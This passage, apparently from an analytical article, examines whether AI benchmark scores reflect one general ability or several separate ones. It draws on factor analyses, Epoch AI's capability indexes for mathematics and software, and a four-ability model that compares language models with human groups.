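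Both studies suggest that the general factor reflects more than release date. Model size may explain some of what remains, because models released in the same month differ greatly in size and cost, and a large model usually beats a small one at nearly everything. Kearns found that the dominant factor in one collection of open models was largely a proxy for size. Zhu points out that adjusting for release date can also remove real differences in ability, since later models are in fact better.

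A general factor doesn't exclude separate abilities, either. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested several possible structures on the answers of more than 4,000 open models to questions from six benchmarks. The structure that did best overall gives model *i* a general ability *g* and a specific ability *f* for each benchmark *k*, so that its tendency to answer question *j* correctly is

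$$y_{ikj} = \lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\,g_i + \lambda^{(f)}_{kj}\,f_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ikj}.$$

The λs are the weights of the two abilities for that question, and ε is everything else. Given one right and one wrong answer that the researchers had held back, this structure rated the right one as more likely to be correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the general ability alone. Hardy and colleagues also found that gains from larger model size on one benchmark can come with worse performance on another.

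However, the specific abilities might be narrow. Skill at a benchmark's question format would count as one, but it would not show whether a model can reason about other people.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. They improve together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work on all of them.

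In the deep world, a mathematics score would remain a good guide even to abilities that no developer has considered. In the contingent world, it is a good guide only to abilities that developers are improving at the same time, and it could become misleading without warning for an ability they neglect. Strategy and common sense are plausibly among the neglected abilities, since the large companies have reported few results on either.

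AI systems' abilities have sometimes been narrow and sometimes general. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialized systems on one language task after another. The experiments by Huan and colleagues, and later ones that followed them, suggest something in between, because training on mathematics improved some other abilities and damaged others.

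Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second principal component. This component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates software as an agent, and negative weights to some vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on agents and programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But the component is only slightly larger than random data would produce, and Epoch AI does not claim that the evidence is conclusive.

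Heavy spending on specialized training data is probably better evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy practice tasks for one industry after another if progress in mathematics improved models in those industries without extra training. They might still buy them in the deep world, though, if practice in each industry improved models in all of them.

Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that models haven't trained on it, and see whether its scores follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what developers trained it on. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample. GENSTRAT's newly generated card games come close to such a benchmark. Scores on them predicted play in other new games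 better than a general leaderboard did, which is some evidence of a separate ability, though there was no comparison with mathematics scores.

### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes versions of its index for single subjects. The ECI gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts a score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

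Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics version of the index, Math-ECI, keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the general version but re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. Suppose a mathematics test has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a general index of 166 should score about 65% on it. If it scores 73% instead, its Math-ECI is 170, because that is the capability at which a model should score 73%.

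Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest general index when it came out in September 2026. It also had a record Math-ECI, but its software index was lower than that of Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | General ECI | Math-ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

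Someone who chose between the two models by their mathematics scores would have picked Astra for programming, although Fable 5.1 did better at it. The differences are modest. Epoch AI estimates that the best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress. Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software isn't certain, because the 90% intervals for several earlier models' general scores are three to five points wide, and a subject index uses fewer tests.

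However, the pattern extends beyond one pair of models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores suggested, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A gap that lasts for years and then shrinks looks more like a result of developers' priorities than a fixed limit on what one model can be good at.

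These indexes can't show whether mathematics or programming has improved faster, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. They also cover subjects that developers already train for intensively. Epoch AI has no comparable index for strategy or everyday reasoning, where finding separate abilities would matter most to the argument for broader tests.

### Two tests of economic benchmarks

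Zhu asked a similar question about four benchmarks that imitate paid work, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench. The study is unusually careful because Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the hypotheses that failed. Zhu applied two tests, and their results disagreed.

One question was whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor after accounting for release date. They don't, by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. Only one factor was larger than random data would produce, and all the benchmarks, including the economic ones, belonged to it.

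In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation, while three factors estimated without the hidden benchmark explained 80.8%. This reduced the unexplained variation by about a sixth, more than luck would easily produce. The improvement appeared with the linear methods that predicted best, but not with methods based on decision trees.

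The two results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a factor has to be large to stand out from random data, while a small amount of extra structure can still improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions of most of the eight other benchmarks, so the information missing from the average is not specifically economic. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the predictions could still draw on the other three. The study therefore shows that a single average loses some information about models, but not that economic tests contain information that academic tests lack.

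None of the twelve benchmarks is a contest against an opponent or a test of everyday inference, so these results provide little evidence about whether either ability is separate. Zhu recommends that benchmark builders run both tests on their benchmarks. The predictive test works only if the collection already contains related benchmarks. For a new kind of ability, Zhu says, builders need an outside criterion, such as performance on a real task that the benchmark is supposed to predict.

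### Adding people to the comparison

The correlations so far all compare models with other models, so they cannot show whether a single scale would also fit people. Most people do almost perfectly on the easier abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have done the opposite. A single scale cannot fit both groups, because it would have to place those people both above and below those models.

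In September 2026, researchers published an extension of Epoch AI's index that gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. It includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. If test-taker *m* has abilities θ, and benchmark *b* has weights *a*, a difficulty *d* and a guessing rate *c*, the expected score is

$$c_b + (1 - c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right),$$

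where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. On a test with four options, *c* is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly equal the difficulty should score 62.5%. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
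|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown for the newest models |

In this analysis, FrontierMath falls under scientific knowledge, not abstract puzzles, so a high score in advanced mathematics is a poor guide to how a model compares with people on puzzles. The science benchmarks evidently reward knowing facts from a whole field, which few individuals do, so the models' lead in science also needs careful interpretation. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6%, experts averaged 81.2%, and skilled generalists scored 22%, which is worse than guessing. Every model since 2023 ranks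 above all the human groups in scientific knowledge, including models that nobody would trust to do research.

The four abilities are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. They agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less expert groups at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still worse than average people at puzzles. But the four-ability analysis predicted held-back scores far better than a version with one ability, so the evidence for more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for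 these particular four.

The analysis predates GPT-6 Astra and predicted that models would reach the experts' level on puzzles in the spring of 2027. Astra has since almost completed ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter, and an offline system has scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so experts probably no longer lead on this type of puzzle. But these scores don't directly show that models have passed experts, because ARC-AGI-3 isn't one of the tests that define the puzzle ability and its human baseline comes from members of the public. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis with the new models.

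If models come to lead on all four abilities, a single scale could again rank them correctly against people. It still wouldn't show the size of each lead, and the ranking would be wrong for any other ability on which people remain ahead.

### When a separate test adds information

A broader test adds little for tracking progress over several years, because nearly every score has risen and a general index, or even a good mathematics test, will usually show which of two models from different years is better. It is more useful for choosing between models released at about the same time. Zhu argues this about leaderboards, since comparing models within one release period removes the shared trend and leaves the differences a buyer needs to know about. Astra and Fable 5.1 are an example. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar split within a single benchmark, AA-Briefcase, where Astra beat its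 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, overall but did worse on presentation quality.

A pattern that holds across dozens of models can still be a poor predictor of an individual model's scores. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, was outstanding on AIME but barely better than GPT-4o on SimpleBench, although the two tests have nearly equal weights in Epoch AI's first component.

Comparisons with people require separate tests for another reason. Correlation measures whether models that score higher on one test also score higher on another, but not how high those scores are. If every model scored half as much on everyday questions as on mathematics, the correlation would be perfect, but a model with full marks in mathematics would still miss half of the everyday questions. Researchers could convert one score into the other only after giving models an everyday test to find the ratio, and they would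 have to repeat the test from time to time because a change in training could alter it. The conversion would also be useless for people, whose strengths differ from models'.

A separate test also helps predict how a model will do in a new setting, especially one that developers haven't trained for. The deep and contingent explanations have different implications for such settings, and since nobody knows which is closer to the truth, it is safer not to rely on a general score. The general index may well predict which model will do best without showing whether that model is good enough. In Hong's test, for example, the two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. An organization that wants to use a model for negotiation or for advising customers would learn more from a few dozen realistic cases of its own than from a more precise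 score on a mathematics test.
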